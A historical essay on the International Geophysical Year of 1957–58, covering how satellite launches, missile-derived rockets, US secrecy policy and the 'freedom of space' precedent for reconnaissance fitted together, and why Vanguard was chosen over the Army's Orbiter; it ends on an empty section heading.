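# Satellites, Rockets and Military Secrecy in the International Geophysical Year, 1957–58

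## The research year and the rockets it depended on

The International Geophysical Year (IGY) was a coordinated study of the Earth and its surroundings that ran for eighteen months, from 1 July 1957 to 31 December 1958. Scientists from 67 countries measured weather, ocean currents, glaciers, earthquakes, magnetism, gravity, the aurora, cosmic rays and the Sun, on a common timetable and, as far as possible, with common methods. The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1, on 4 October 1957, and the United States launched its first, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958. Both satellites were contributions to the IGY, and both flew on rockets that came out of missile programs. An open research program and secret military work therefore shared hardware, engineers and radio signals, and each government had to decide what to publish.

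### Who ran the Year and who paid

The International Geophysical Year began as a proposal for a third International Polar Year. Lloyd Berkner, an American radio engineer who also advised the Defense and State Departments, made it on 5 April 1950 at a dinner in Silver Spring, Maryland, at the home of James Van Allen, a physicist who sent instruments up in rockets. In the first two polar years, 1882–83 and 1932–33, scientists had observed the Arctic from many stations at once. Berkner saw no reason to wait another 50 years for the third, and the guest of honor, the British geophysicist Sydney Chapman, pointed out that solar activity would reach a maximum in 1957–58. The proposal went through a series of meetings to the International Council of Scientific Unions, a nongovernmental federation of bodies such as the International Scientific Radio Union (Korsmo 2007, *The Genesis of the International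 Geophysical Year*). By then its scope had grown beyond the polar regions. The Danish meteorologist Johannes Egedal argued in 1951 for observations over the whole Earth and later, according to Bulkeley (2008) in *Aspects of the Soviet IGY*, suggested the new name to Chapman.

The Council handed the planning to a special committee known by its French initials, CSAGI, with Chapman as president and Berkner as vice-president. CSAGI worked out what to measure, where the network had gaps and on which days everyone should observe at once. National committees made the observations. In the United States, the National Academy of Sciences, a self-governing body that advises the government, appointed the US National Committee at the end of 1952 under the geophysicist Joseph Kaplan. The Soviet Academy of Sciences was first invited in September 1952 but signaled its acceptance only in March 1954, a year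 after Stalin's death. Lyubovtseva, Gvishiani and colleagues (2020), in *Sixtieth anniversary of the International Geophysical Year (1957–2017)*, describe a government resolution of June 1956 that required state bodies to carry out the Soviet committee's plans; twenty ministries and departments took part.

Bulkeley gives a world total of 2,456 fixed stations, of which the United States ran 558, the Soviet Union 223 and Britain 129. Headcounts are much less precise, ranging from nearly 30,000 scientists in the Eisenhower Library's *International Geophysical Year (IGY)* to 60,000 in Walsh (2001), in *Communicating Science in the Sputnik Era*, and about 300,000 in Lyubovtseva and colleagues, presumably because some counts include technicians and routine weather observers.

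Governments paid for most of this. The American committee considered seeking money from Congress, federal agencies including the Department of Defense, and private foundations, according to its own report, which the National Academies hold. In November 1953 it decided to approach Congress through the National Science Foundation, the civilian agency for basic research. Congress authorized $13 million the following June and had appropriated $38 million by mid-1957. The Dartmouth Alumni Magazine reported an estimate that the Defense Department's logistic support was worth several times that amount. Much of the American program's full cost was therefore military, although its budget and direction were civilian. Soviet planners started with 13 million roubles and by 1958 expected to spend about 25 million.

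CSAGI's planners also made the free availability of data a condition of the program. Many geophysical measurements had remained secret after the war. National committees would now send standardized measurements to World Data Centers, which would store, catalog and copy them. The United States offered to host one center, the Soviet Union offered another, and institutions in Europe and Japan shared a third, so that no single disaster could destroy the record. Any researcher who could reach a center had a right to use it. The commitment covered only measurements, which scientists remained free to interpret at home, and participants kept it least well for rockets and satellites.

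### Rockets that went up and fell back

The atmosphere absorbs the Sun's X-rays and much of its ultraviolet light, so an instrument has to climb above most of the air to record them. Researchers had tried kites, then balloons, then aircraft (Corliss, *NASA Sounding Rockets, 1958-1968*, 1971). After 1945 they turned to sounding rockets, which carry instruments up on a nearly vertical path and fall back within minutes.

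The first rocket the researchers used was the V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany had fired at London. The US Army had captured about a hundred of them. NASA's *Vanguard*, a history of an early American satellite project, recounts that the Army brought them to White Sands in New Mexico along with German specialists, and invited universities and other agencies to put instruments where the explosive had been. A V-2 could lift a metric ton to 160 kilometers (100 miles), so researchers didn't have to make their instruments small. One physicist measured air pressure with a car headlight bulb whose tip he had knocked off.

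Crashes destroyed much of the equipment, so most readings had to be sent down by radio during the flight, a method called telemetry. Each instrument's reading controls part of a radio signal, which a receiver on the ground can turn back into numbers if the listener knows which part belongs to which instrument and on what scale. The first telemetry set that the Naval Research Laboratory built for the V-2 had 23 channels. Radar, radio and cameras separately tracked the rocket's position, because a pressure reading is useless without the height at which the instrument took it.

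The supply of V-2s was bound to run out. Van Allen's group at Johns Hopkins University oversaw development of the Aerobee, a smaller and much cheaper rocket that became the mainstay of American upper-atmosphere research. The group fired some from a ship in the Pacific to compare readings at different latitudes. The Naval Research Laboratory wanted a larger rocket that it could steer, so the Glenn L. Martin Company built the Viking. It had a largely aluminum structure, a motor that swiveled to change direction, and gas jets that kept the rocket steady after the engine cut off. The first Viking reached 50 miles in 1949, and the eleventh reached 158 miles in May 1954. Hardly any scientists could afford a Viking, because a single one would have taken a research group's entire annual budget of perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars.

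The people who flew these experiments met as a volunteer panel with no charter, founded in February 1946 and later named the Upper Atmosphere Rocket Research Panel. Its members came from universities, military laboratories and General Electric, which launched the V-2s for the Army. They advised on who should get space on each rocket and criticized one another's results. S. A. Curtis, of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, credits the panel with setting a pattern for later scientific advisory bodies. Several of its members later planned the rocket and satellite work of the IGY.

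The panel also had an early dispute with the military over secrecy. At the start, an Army colonel, H. N. Toftoy, had ruled that V-2 firing schedules, design and flight information would be open. The scientists needed the design data because they calculated air density from pressure measured along the surface of the moving rocket, and they could not interpret those measurements without knowing the rocket's aerodynamics. But the military paid for the research, and panel members defended their budgets by listing its military uses, including missile guidance and the detection of distant nuclear explosions. The more persuasive that argument was, the harder it became to explain why the results should be public. When the military raised the question again in October 1952, the panel voted unanimously to resist, arguing that specific applications might be secret but the scientific data should not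 be, and it prevailed.

### What an orbit takes

A sounding rocket could observe the Sun from above the atmosphere only briefly, so it missed any flare that occurred after it came down. In 1954 the radio scientists' union asked instead for "continuous monitoring" of solar ultraviolet and X-rays by satellite, especially during flares. A satellite could also pass over every longitude, and even a plain metal ball would be useful, because the decay of its orbit would show the density of the air at heights where estimates were poor. Some scientists worried that satellites would take funding from sounding rockets, which were still needed to take readings at one height after another.

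To stay up, a satellite needs sideways speed as well as height. In February 1949 the Army sent a small rocket mounted on a V-2 to 250 miles, the altitude at which the US National Committee would later plan to put its satellites, but the rocket lacked that speed and fell back to Earth. Gravity pulls on a satellite the whole time, but if the satellite moves fast enough, the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls, and it stays in orbit. This takes a speed of nearly 5 miles per second at 150 miles up and about 4½ at 500 miles. The satellite needs no engine to keep going, though at 150 miles thin air will bring it down in a day or so. At 500 miles, engineers expected it to last for decades.

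The launch vehicle is the rocket that gives the satellite its height and speed. It usually has several stages, each of which drops away when its fuel is gone so that the next does not have to push dead weight. The last stage must also release the satellite in nearly the right direction. Three rocket specialists who studied the problem for the US National Committee in February 1955 concluded that this required less precision than several existing guided missile projects did.

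An intercontinental missile needs much the same rocket as a satellite. Louis Ridenour of Project Rand, a research group that worked for the Air Force, put the required initial velocity at 4.4 miles per second for a missile and 5.4 for a satellite (the satellite figure exceeds orbital speed because the rocket slows as it climbs). He offered the comparison in 1948 as a reason to pay for satellites, but it did not persuade the Pentagon's advisers, who had found no military or scientific use that justified the cost.

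That cost is the main reason only military programs had large enough rockets. Walsh cites Rand's 1946 estimate of $150 million for a satellite, more than ten times what Congress first authorized for the whole American IGY. Universities could not raise that much, and the National Science Foundation's charter barred it from funding applied development. The armed services could spend that much, but for weapons. When the Secretary of Defense disclosed in December 1948 that the services were studying satellites, letter-writers protested the waste, and the Navy dropped a large research rocket it had hoped to build. An Air Force missile contract later produced the engine that launched Explorer 1. The Soviet satellite also depended on missile engineers. Bulkeley finds that both countries had a lobby of scientists and military rocket engineers, with the engineers more influential in the Soviet Union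 and the scientists more influential in the United States.

### The resolution of 4 October 1954

Many of the Americans who had studied satellites most closely could not talk about them because of secrecy rules. The physicist S. Fred Singer felt no such restraint. He proposed a 45-kilogram scientific satellite at a congress in Zurich in 1953 and kept proposing it. In *The Academy of Sciences Stakes a Claim*, Homer Newell of the Naval Research Laboratory recalls that this irritated colleagues who thought Singer's estimates too optimistic and knew of better methods, but were not allowed to say so. Newell still credits Singer with making other scientists want satellites.

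In September 1954 two of the international unions passed resolutions in favor. On the eve of CSAGI's meeting in Rome, Berkner called a group of American colleagues to his hotel room to discuss whether the idea was sound. They argued for six hours, mainly over whether anything small enough to launch could carry instruments worth the money. Newell warned that batteries might bubble in weightlessness. Athelstan Spilhaus, a dean at the University of Minnesota, banged his fist and shouted that they would get batteries that didn't bubble. He and Berkner also said that the first country to succeed would gain prestige.

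The group agreed to go ahead, and CSAGI adopted the proposal on 4 October. It cited "the advanced state of present rocket techniques" and recommended "that thought be given to the launching of small satellite vehicles", to their instruments, and to problems such as power supply and telemetry. CSAGI did not name a country or a rocket, or set rules on what a launching nation would have to disclose.

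NASA and Korsmo both say the Soviet delegates listened to all this in silence. Bulkeley, who worked from the Soviet Academy's archives, explains that the delegates had spent most of the meeting visiting volcanoes and seismological institutes in southern Italy, and came back for the closing session with instructions that did not mention satellites. Their silence is therefore poor evidence of what Soviet engineers were planning.

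### Four things to open or to close

"There was a haze of ambiguity that hung over our work," Van Allen told Walsh in July 2000. American scientists often could not tell whether their work was secret. They understood not to discuss the performance of the rockets, the telemetry and electronics, or the launch system, and otherwise relied on what Van Allen called "sort of an honor system". The situation becomes somewhat clearer if one separates four things that a government could independently decide to disclose or keep secret: the satellite with its instruments, the launch vehicle, the tracking and telemetry, and the purpose.

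The US National Committee was unequivocal that foreign scientists should be free to inspect the satellite before launch, and it proposed inviting them to help with the instruments.

The committee had more trouble with the launch vehicle. On 6 May 1955 Kaplan wrote to the National Science Foundation that the vehicles raised no fundamental problem of secrecy, because Vikings and Aerobees could be combined to do the job and both were sold commercially. He asked for $7.5 million of a $9.7 million satellite budget to buy about ten vehicle systems, partly to make the project visibly civilian. Twelve days later, however, the U.S. National Committee for the International Geophysical Year's *Summary Minutes of the Eighth Meeting* (1955) record the expectation that the vehicle, its fuel and the launching system would probably bring "unavoidable security problems". The government's choice of rocket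 mattered because the project could be almost entirely open if it used a research rocket, but not if it used a missile.

A satellite's orbit is harder to hide than the readings it sends by telemetry. The astronomer Fred Whipple calculated that a white sphere 20 inches across would look like a sixth-magnitude star at dawn or dusk, at the limit of the naked eye and easy to find with binoculars. From enough sightings, an astronomer can work out the orbital elements, the few numbers that describe an orbit, and use them to predict where the satellite will be next, so no government could keep an orbit secret for long. But a foreign listener can record every telemetry tone and still not know what any of them measures. A country could therefore publish the orbit and keep the readings secret.

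On the eve of the Year, President Eisenhower told a radio and television audience that its most important result would be to show that nations could work together. The satellite had been planned less publicly. Kaplan called it the "Long Playing Rocket", after the new long-playing records, and NASA notes that the name also guarded against early publicity. At the meeting of 18 May 1955, Kaplan asked members to keep the discussion confidential until the government had settled its policy. Two days later the National Security Council had a draft of that policy, under which the scientific satellite would also set a legal precedent for reconnaissance.

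## A civilian satellite as a legal precedent for reconnaissance

In 1955 an aircraft that crossed a frontier without permission broke international law, but it was unclear whether a satellite would. The Chicago Convention of 1944 recognized each state's sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, but no treaty fixed how high that airspace reached or who had jurisdiction beyond it. If sovereignty extended upward without limit, a satellite would need the consent of every country it passed over. American officials preferred to treat space like the high seas, so that a satellite could pass over any country without consent. They called this "freedom of space" and wanted to establish it before the United States put a camera in orbit.

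### Rand, the Killian panel and the Air Force

The idea of the camera was nearly ten years old by then. In *Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, the historian R. Cargill Hall traces it to a 1946 study in which Rand's engineers ruled out using satellites to carry weapons and proposed using them for weather observation, reconnaissance and relaying messages. By the early 1950s Rand's staff agreed that observing the ground was the most valuable use. They had also begun to consider how other countries would react. Participants at a 1949 conference at Rand discussed the political and psychological effects of satellites, and Paul Kecskemeti addressed the same problems in a Rand memorandum dated 4 October 1950.

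Satellites made overflight a political problem because an orbit fixes in advance which countries a satellite will cross, while a pilot can photograph a country from outside its border. In 1952 the Air Force asked the Beacon Hill group, fifteen scientists and engineers, how to improve aerial reconnaissance. They recommended flying better cameras near Soviet territory and warned that actual intrusion needed political approval "at the highest level". They mentioned satellites only in passing, as future vehicles that would certainly have to intrude.

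Rand's final report on the subject, *Project Feed Back*, appeared on 1 March 1954. It described a satellite carrying a television camera in a near-polar orbit, so that the Earth's rotation would bring one strip of territory after another into view. The plane of the orbit would rotate once a year, in step with the Sun, to give the camera good daylight in every season. Rand's engineers expected 30 million pictures a year, as many as the Air Force's photographic archive had collected in the previous 25 years.

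President Eisenhower wanted such pictures because he feared a surprise attack. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and American agencies knew very little about its forces. In March 1954 Eisenhower told scientific advisers that modern weapons gave an advantage to a closed society, which could prepare an attack in secret. They formed what became the Technological Capabilities Panel, usually called the Killian panel after its chairman, Massachusetts Institute of Technology president James Killian.

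In the intelligence section of its report of 14 February 1955, the panel recommended starting at once on a small scientific satellite that would fly above national airspace and so establish freedom of space for later military satellites. According to Hall, Killian himself thought Rand's reconnaissance satellite a "peripheral project" and would not support it until after Sputnik. The panel had more confidence in the U-2, a very high-flying spy plane that Eisenhower had approved in November 1954. The aircraft was so secret that the panel left it out of the main report. Hall (1992) says in *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, an earlier version of the essay, that a classified annex contained the plan.

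The Air Force was meanwhile turning Rand's proposal into a program. It called for design studies in November 1954, and on 16 March 1955 it issued a formal requirement for a reconnaissance satellite named WS-117L. The satellite would weigh thousands of pounds, launch on the Atlas ICBM and enter service in the mid-1960s. Two days before the requirement, Joseph Kaplan had written to the National Academy of Sciences and the National Science Foundation on behalf of the US National Committee to ask for a satellite of about fifty pounds that foreigners could inspect.

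Donald Quarles, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Development, brought the two efforts together. He agreed with the Killian panel about a small satellite, urged one for the IGY, and drafted a policy for launching it.

### What NSC 5520 provided

The Defense Department's draft was circulating by 13 May 1955. At the department's request, the National Security Council's Planning Board prepared the version that went to the Council on 20 May as NSC 5520. The text changed between the two versions. Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the President, commented on the earlier draft and cited a paragraph 11 C that recommended exploratory work on a more sophisticated satellite. In NSC 5520, paragraph 11 is a single sentence with no lettered parts. A surviving copy of NSC 5520 is filed with the Council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957), a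 memorandum issued a week after Sputnik.

The drafters proposed to orbit a satellite of 5 to 10 pounds in 1957–58, for about $20 million, using rocket components adapted from missile programs. They expected it to yield data on air drag, the ionosphere and the Earth's gravity field, all of which had uses in missile research and military communications. In paragraph 6 they wrote that the first nation to launch would gain "considerable prestige and psychological benefits", partly because other countries would see how close the technology was to that of an intercontinental missile. The satellite would also test the principle of freedom of space. Preliminary studies had found no legal obstacle to a launch, although government lawyers were still examining what the principle implied. In case the public was alarmed, the drafters also prepared an explanation that a satellite could not drop a bomb,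 because anything it released would continue alongside it in orbit.

Under Paragraph 9, the satellite itself and much of the information about its orbit would be public, but the means of launching would be classified. Both parts of this rule served the government. Other states can accept a satellite's passage as lawful only if they know about it, so a secret satellite could not have set a precedent. The government could still keep the rocket's workings secret without weakening that precedent.

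Paragraph 12 recommended launching "under international auspices, such as the International Geophysical Year", to emphasize peaceful purposes, but only on four conditions. The arrangement had to:

- preserve American freedom of action in satellites and related programs;
- avoid delaying the satellite program or related research and development;
- protect classified information, including the means of launching;
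- involve no action implying that a country under the satellite's path had to consent in advance.

The last condition is central to the legal plan. If the United States had asked permission for a harmless scientific satellite, it would have conceded that permission was necessary, even if every government had agreed. Any government could then have refused permission for a satellite with a camera. The IGY offered a way to avoid asking. CSAGI had already recommended satellites, so an American launch would have the endorsement of an international scientific body with Soviet members, even though no government would have consented to it.

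A technical annex shows how cautious the proposed test was. A satellite launched from Florida could travel no farther than 35° north or south of the equator. It would cross nearly every country in that band, which, according to the annex, might add substantially to the diplomatic negotiations. It would not have crossed the Soviet Union, whose southernmost point lay just north of the band. The equatorial orbit the US National Committee had in mind would have stayed even farther away. The United States was planning to establish the right of overflight over countries that were unlikely to contest it, and to rely on that right later over the Soviet Union, which would contest it.

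Declassification reviewers removed several passages from NSC 5520 at points where reconnaissance would naturally come up. They deleted a phrase from the summary of the Killian panel's advice and all of paragraph 5. Paragraph 8 lists the freedoms that participation in the IGY must not compromise, but the reviewers left only the first, the freedom to proceed outside the IGY. Paragraph 11 requires that the scientific satellite not delay "continued research", but the reviewers deleted the words that specify what kind of research.

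Two descriptions of NSC 5520 indicate what the cuts contain. NASA's editors write, in their introduction to the White House announcement, *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (1955), that NSC 5520 recommended developing satellites for reconnaissance as well as one for the IGY. Hall adds that the Council saw the scientific satellites as technical precursors of the military ones. Neither point appears in the censored text, which shows that the government wanted freedom of space but not why.

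Rockefeller's comments, dated 17 May, went to the Council as an annex. He was concerned about prestige, calling the satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose", and he expected Soviet propagandists to play on superstition and on fears of attack from above. To counter this, he wanted "many voices speaking for numbers of nations" in support, which the IGY could supply. He also wanted Washington to make its offer public at the moment it went to the IGY's organizers, because Soviet scientists belonged to the organization and would hear of it immediately. Moscow might then offer a satellite of its own or announce that it had already launched one. Rockefeller suggested that the American ambassador to the United Nations make the announcement and promise to share what was learned from the satellite in flight, though the method of launching would "needless to say" be excluded.

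The Council endorsed the paper on 26 May 1955, and Eisenhower approved it the following day, "after sleeping on it".

### What the scientists and the generals were told

The US National Committee got most of what it had asked for. The new policy did not promise that foreigners could inspect the satellite, but the surviving text did not rule it out. Kaplan had hoped to keep the rocket open too, but the committee did not get this.

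The committee's members also knew that the decision was not theirs. Kaplan's papers for the Science Foundation listed approval by the National Security Council among the steps ahead, and a representative of Quarles's office sat with the committee on 18 May. The minutes of the U.S. National Committee for the International Geophysical Year record Kaplan's request for confidentiality, a discussion of the project's scientific, financial and political aspects, and its approval with one dissent. They do not mention reconnaissance or a legal precedent. Individual members with military connections may have known more, but the committee as a body gave the scientific judgment it was asked for.

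Military men outside the small group around the President did not know either, and some resented it. In 1956 the administration stopped officials from discussing spaceflight in public, to avoid an international argument about freedom of space. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile and satellite work, said in a speech in February 1957 that the service was ready to move rapidly into space. The next day the Pentagon told him not to use the word "space" in future speeches. Nearly thirty years later he still called the IGY effort "kind of a scientific boondoggle".

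Setting the precedent also delayed the Air Force's reconnaissance satellite. In November 1956 Quarles, by then Secretary of the Air Force, ordered the service to stop all work toward building the WS-117L vehicle, and forbade even a mockup without his personal permission. No military satellite was to reach orbit before a scientific one. Schriever recalled receiving $10 million that he could spend only on developing components. The restriction lasted until September 1957. The delay suggests that the civilian satellite was more than a cover story for reconnaissance. Its sponsors held up the military program because they thought the order of launches mattered legally.

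Hall goes further and calls the IGY satellite a "stalking horse" for the military one. The fourth condition in NSC 5520 and Quarles's order of 1956 support that reading, but they do not show that reconnaissance was the only motive, or everyone's main one. When the estimated cost reached $110 million, the Council met on 10 May 1957 to decide whether to continue. In the memorandum of that discussion, which its editors abridged, Eisenhower complained about expensive instruments and said that national prestige depended on getting a satellite into orbit, not on what it carried. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, warned that the Soviet Union would exploit an American withdrawal. The Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, argued that a project whose results would go freely to the whole world was pure research, and that his department could not properly pay for it as vital to national security.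 Nobody in the published text mentions freedom of space, but this is weak evidence that they had forgotten it, since Eisenhower kept his most sensitive intelligence projects out of Council discussions. Prestige was plainly enough to keep the satellite project going. Historians dispute whether security motives also explain the rest of the IGY.

### Open Skies and the camera balloons

Soviet consent would have solved the legal problem for aircraft as well as satellites, and Eisenhower sought it. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other facilities for aerial photography of their territory, a plan journalists named Open Skies. The Soviet leaders, Nikolai Bulganin and Nikita Khrushchev, privately rejected it the same day as an attempt to "accumulate target information". Eisenhower later said he had known they would refuse but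 "thought it was a good move".

Six days after the proposal, he met Quarles, Alan Waterman of the National Science Foundation and Herbert Hoover Jr. of the State Department to decide how to announce the satellite. They agreed to present it as a contribution to world science and not to link it to military missiles. The press secretary, James Hagerty, released the statement on 29 July, after an oral briefing the day before. It announced plans for "small unmanned, Earth circling satellites" as part of American participation in the IGY. The Science Foundation would direct the project, with logistic and technical support from the Defense Department. A committee under Quarles then chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket over the Army's proposal.

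The announcement was accurate but incomplete. It omitted the legal precedent and played down the satellite's connection to missile technology, even though, according to NSC 5520, part of the prestige was supposed to come from that "unmistakable relationship."

The following winter, the Air Force sent camera balloons through Soviet airspace. With Eisenhower's approval, it began launching them from Western Europe in early January 1956 and released 516 in four weeks. Each carried an automatic camera in a gondola. The wind took the balloons east across the Soviet Union, and those that reached the far side dropped their gondolas by parachute for cargo planes to catch near Japan and Alaska. Sixty-seven gondolas got that far, and the Air Force recovered 44. Nobody could steer the balloons, so a camera was as likely to photograph clouds or forest as an airfield.

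Hall has no doubt that the flights violated Soviet sovereignty. Many gondolas came down in the Soviet Union, the Soviet government protested strongly, and Eisenhower canceled the program on 6 February. The U-2, which began crossing Soviet territory that summer, could go where its pilot wanted, but its flights were no more lawful. Soviet diplomats also protested privately about these flights. Eisenhower regarded them as a grave violation of sovereignty and personally approved each one.

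The balloons, the U-2 and the planned reconnaissance satellite were all meant to photograph the Soviet interior without Soviet permission. The legal case for the satellite rested entirely on its height. No rule fixed where airspace ended, so that case would depend on whether other governments accepted it.

### Whether silence amounted to consent

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 on 4 October 1957 into an orbit inclined at 65 degrees to the equator, which took it over the United States and most of the inhabited world. The Soviet government asked no one's permission, and no government protested. On 8 October Quarles, now Deputy Secretary of Defense, told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally "done us a good turn", because their satellite had established that space was free to all. Eisenhower responded by asking about a reconnaissance satellite. The abridged record in the State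 Department's published documents omits his question, which Hall takes from the historian Walter McDougall.

The next day Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters that the satellite and the Soviet missile were "related only indirectly". He also said that the "intelligence aspects" of Sputnik were nothing to fear at that moment, but hardly anyone noticed the remark. On 10 October, Quarles raised freedom of space again at the National Security Council.

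In 1955, NSC 5520 warned that a Soviet first would be damaging, and Rockefeller thought it would be intolerable. Quarles's remark is sometimes taken as a sign that Washington was content to come second, but the documents of that year don't support this. He had found a consolation in an event that he and his colleagues had hoped to prevent.

The Soviet satellite was still a substantial consolation for the United States because it flew over American territory, while the planned American satellite could not have crossed the Soviet Union. After flying over other countries without asking permission, the Soviet government would find it awkward to demand that others ask. No state objected to the first Explorer and Vanguard satellites in early 1958 either, but they stayed too far south to cross the Soviet Union, so the Soviet government's silence about them proves very little.

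States can make law without a treaty by acting in a certain way and accepting that the law permits it. A government that knows of a practice, has reason to object and says nothing may be taken to have accepted it. The American position went beyond silence. In May 1958 a member of a House committee doubted that the United States should leave Soviet reconnaissance satellites unchallenged. Quarles replied that objects in orbit had "an international character by the very nature of their position there", and that he would not seek to object, but he was careful to speak only for the Department of Defense.

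The inference is weaker for other governments. None of them could have stopped a satellite, and a protest would have set them against a popular scientific undertaking. They may have stayed silent because they considered the overflight legal, or only because they could do nothing useful about it. Their silence also concerned only a scientific satellite launched for the IGY. When a United Nations committee later accepted that space vehicles could pass over any territory, it limited the principle to "peaceful uses of outer space". American officials responded by classing reconnaissance as a peaceful use because it was defensive rather than aggressive, but other states had not committed themselves to that definition by their response to Sputnik.

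The administration seems not to have considered the matter settled. A policy directive of June 1958 called for a "political framework" that would show reconnaissance satellites in the most favorable light. That October Roy Johnson, who directed the Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency, ordered the Air Force to stop using the designation "Weapon System", the "WS" in WS-117L. He wanted to reduce "the effectiveness of possible diplomatic protest" when the satellites flew. A year after Sputnik, the officials in charge still expected that other governments might object to a satellite with a camera. They would find out only with the launches of Corona, the secret program to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit.

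## Choosing Vanguard over the Army's rocket

When the White House announced the satellite on 29 July 1955, the government had not yet chosen a launch vehicle. Quarles had asked eight advisers to consider the choice. They were known as the Stewart Committee after their chairman, Homer Stewart of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During July, the Air Force and the Army each proposed a ballistic missile to the committee, and the Navy proposed a research rocket.

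### Three proposals

The Air Force's spokesman told the committee that Atlas, the ICBM then in development, could put hundreds or even thousands of pounds into orbit. He also admitted that a satellite would compete with the missile for facilities, engines and skilled staff. According to *Selecting a Satellite Plan*, a chapter of NASA's Vanguard history, the Air Force submitted its plan only in case the other two proved unacceptable, and the committee shelved it.

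The Army's proposal, Orbiter, came from Wernher von Braun, who had developed the V-2 for Germany and was designing missiles at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. He wanted to put three stages of small solid-fuel rockets on top of a Redstone, a missile with a range of about 200 miles. The Office of Naval Research was a partner in Orbiter, so the Navy had a stake in both leading plans.

The Naval Research Laboratory proposed to strip the Viking of its fins, give it a new engine and add two upper stages. The committee preferred a version whose second stage was an Aerobee-Hi, an improved Aerobee. This version would take six months longer to develop than one with two solid-fuel stages, but it would carry the satellite to about 300 miles before the final push. At that height the push could be off by as much as 2 degrees, compared with 0.67 degrees at 200 miles, so a simpler steering mechanism would do.

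| | Atlas (Air Force) | Orbiter (Army) | Viking-based (Naval Research Laboratory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 150 pounds or more | 5 pounds at first | Up to 40 pounds |
| Stages | Two | Four | Three |
| Tracking | Little detail | Optical, with radio added by July | Minitrack radio system, plus optical |
| Readiness | First Atlas-B flights due in early 1958 | Redstone already under test | Upper stages only partly designed |
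| Classification | Weapon, secret | Weapon, secret | Research rocket, but with secret guidance and control |
| First cost estimate | $16.35 million | $17.7 million | None in July; $12 million in August |

The difference in payload mattered to the scientists because the rocket panel of the U.S. National Committee for the International Geophysical Year had concluded in March 1955 that a satellite would have to weigh about thirty pounds to carry instruments and power. The Laboratory's plan left gaps about the rocket, including how the satellite would separate from the third stage, but it was precise about the satellite. Of the satellite's 34 pounds, the casing would take 8, the scientific instruments 10, the batteries 12, the tracking equipment 2, and the telemetry equipment 2.

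The Laboratory also had a better way to find the satellite in orbit. Milton Rosen, who ran its rocket work, asked a colleague to check Fred Whipple's calculation that a small satellite would be visible. The colleague agreed, but put the odds of finding it by eye or telescope at one in a million, as American Spacecraft recounts. John Mengel, who led the tracking group, compared the task to spotting a golf ball that a pilot had dropped from a jet at 60,000 feet. His group's system, Minitrack, put a thirteen-ounce radio transmitter in the satellite and pairs of antennas on the ground. The signal reached one antenna of a pair slightly before the other, and the difference gave the satellite's direction, by day or night and through cloud. Orbiter's planners had at first relied on optical tracking alone. By July they had added radio, and one of the two systems they were considering used the Laboratory's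 transmitter.

### The vote and the appeal

The committee voted on 3 August. Three members chose the Laboratory's plan, while Stewart and Clifford Furnas chose Orbiter. Two others said they were not missile experts and joined the larger side, for a result of five to two. The eighth member, Professor McMath of the University of Michigan Observatory, was ill and absent. According to rumor, he later said he would have voted for Orbiter. His vote would have split the experts three to three, and the two undecided members might then have gone the other way.

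The Army appealed. In a memorandum of 15 August, Major General Leslie Simon of the Ordnance Corps promised a first orbital flight in January 1957 if the Army got immediate approval. He added that the Soviet Union might well be ready to launch by then, so the United States should make every effort to meet that date for the sake of its prestige. He also offered a Redstone with a much more powerful engine that could orbit 162 pounds by August 1957, though the Army never built it. Simon warned that new missiles took at least five years to develop, so the Viking plan would probably miss the IGY. Quarles's policy council postponed its choice for two weeks, and Quarles asked the Stewart Committee to look at Orbiter again.

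The Navy then got a second hearing too. Rosen had estimated that a first launch would take 30 months. The Glenn L. Martin Company, which built the Viking, thought 18 months would be enough, the same time the Army was promising. Rosen gave the committee the shorter figure against his better judgment because, he recalled, "we were fighting for our lives". He attached messages from the main contractors, in which three engine makers promised first deliveries within nine to eleven months. The committee now thought the two plans would take about the same time, and it kept to its decision. On 9 September the Deputy Secretary of Defense formally put the Navy in charge. The project, which the Navy named Vanguard, first put a satellite into orbit 30 months later, in March 1958.

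### Instruments, missiles and service rivalry

The committee agreed unanimously only that the Laboratory had the better instruments and tracking. Furnas wrote in *Life* magazine in October 1957 that members would have liked to recommend the Army's rocket with the Navy's satellite on top, but no service would share staff, money or sometimes even information with a project that brought credit to another. They decided, he wrote, that "breaking the space barrier would be an easier task than breaking the interservice barrier". After that, he thought, the choice was a toss-up. Furnas had voted for the Army, so he had no reason to make the outcome look inevitable. On his account, service rivalry forced the committee to choose between complete packages, and the Navy's instruments made up for its less developed rocket.

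Members disagreed about the rockets themselves. One member, George Clement, went to Alabama on 28 July to inspect the Redstone and came back convinced that it was too heavy for the job. The majority distrusted Orbiter's clusters of small rockets, which all had to work together, and thought the Viking design could lead to better space vehicles later. Stewart and Furnas replied that the Redstone had power to spare, whereas the Viking plan left margins at "the limit of current engineering knowledge". NASA judges that the majority was right about the Viking design's potential. The minority was also right to fear delay.

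The wish to protect missile programs explains the rejection of Atlas better than that of the Redstone. Time's *National Affairs* reported in October 1957 that the Pentagon had kept Vanguard separate mainly so that it would not interfere with ballistic missiles. But both sides of the committee claimed that their choice would avoid interference. The majority expected the Viking to use an engine that no weapon needed, while the minority pointed out that the Redstone already had its own test facilities. General Simon argued that a satellite would help the missile, because the missile's designers were finishing their work and might leave without a new challenge.

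The committee knew from the start that the guidance and control of any launch vehicle would be secret, and it spent little time on the subject. Many scientists outside the Pentagon assumed that it had rejected the Redstone because the rocket was a secret weapon and the Viking was not, but NASA calls this a misconception. Stewart said in 1960 that some members disliked the idea of launching an American satellite on a descendant of the V-2, but he thought this had little effect on the result. Supporters of the Viking also argued that science and weapons should be as separate as possible. NASA infers that they wanted a laboratory with civilian staff to run the project for the same reason, although they did not say so outright.

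### The case for a hidden motive

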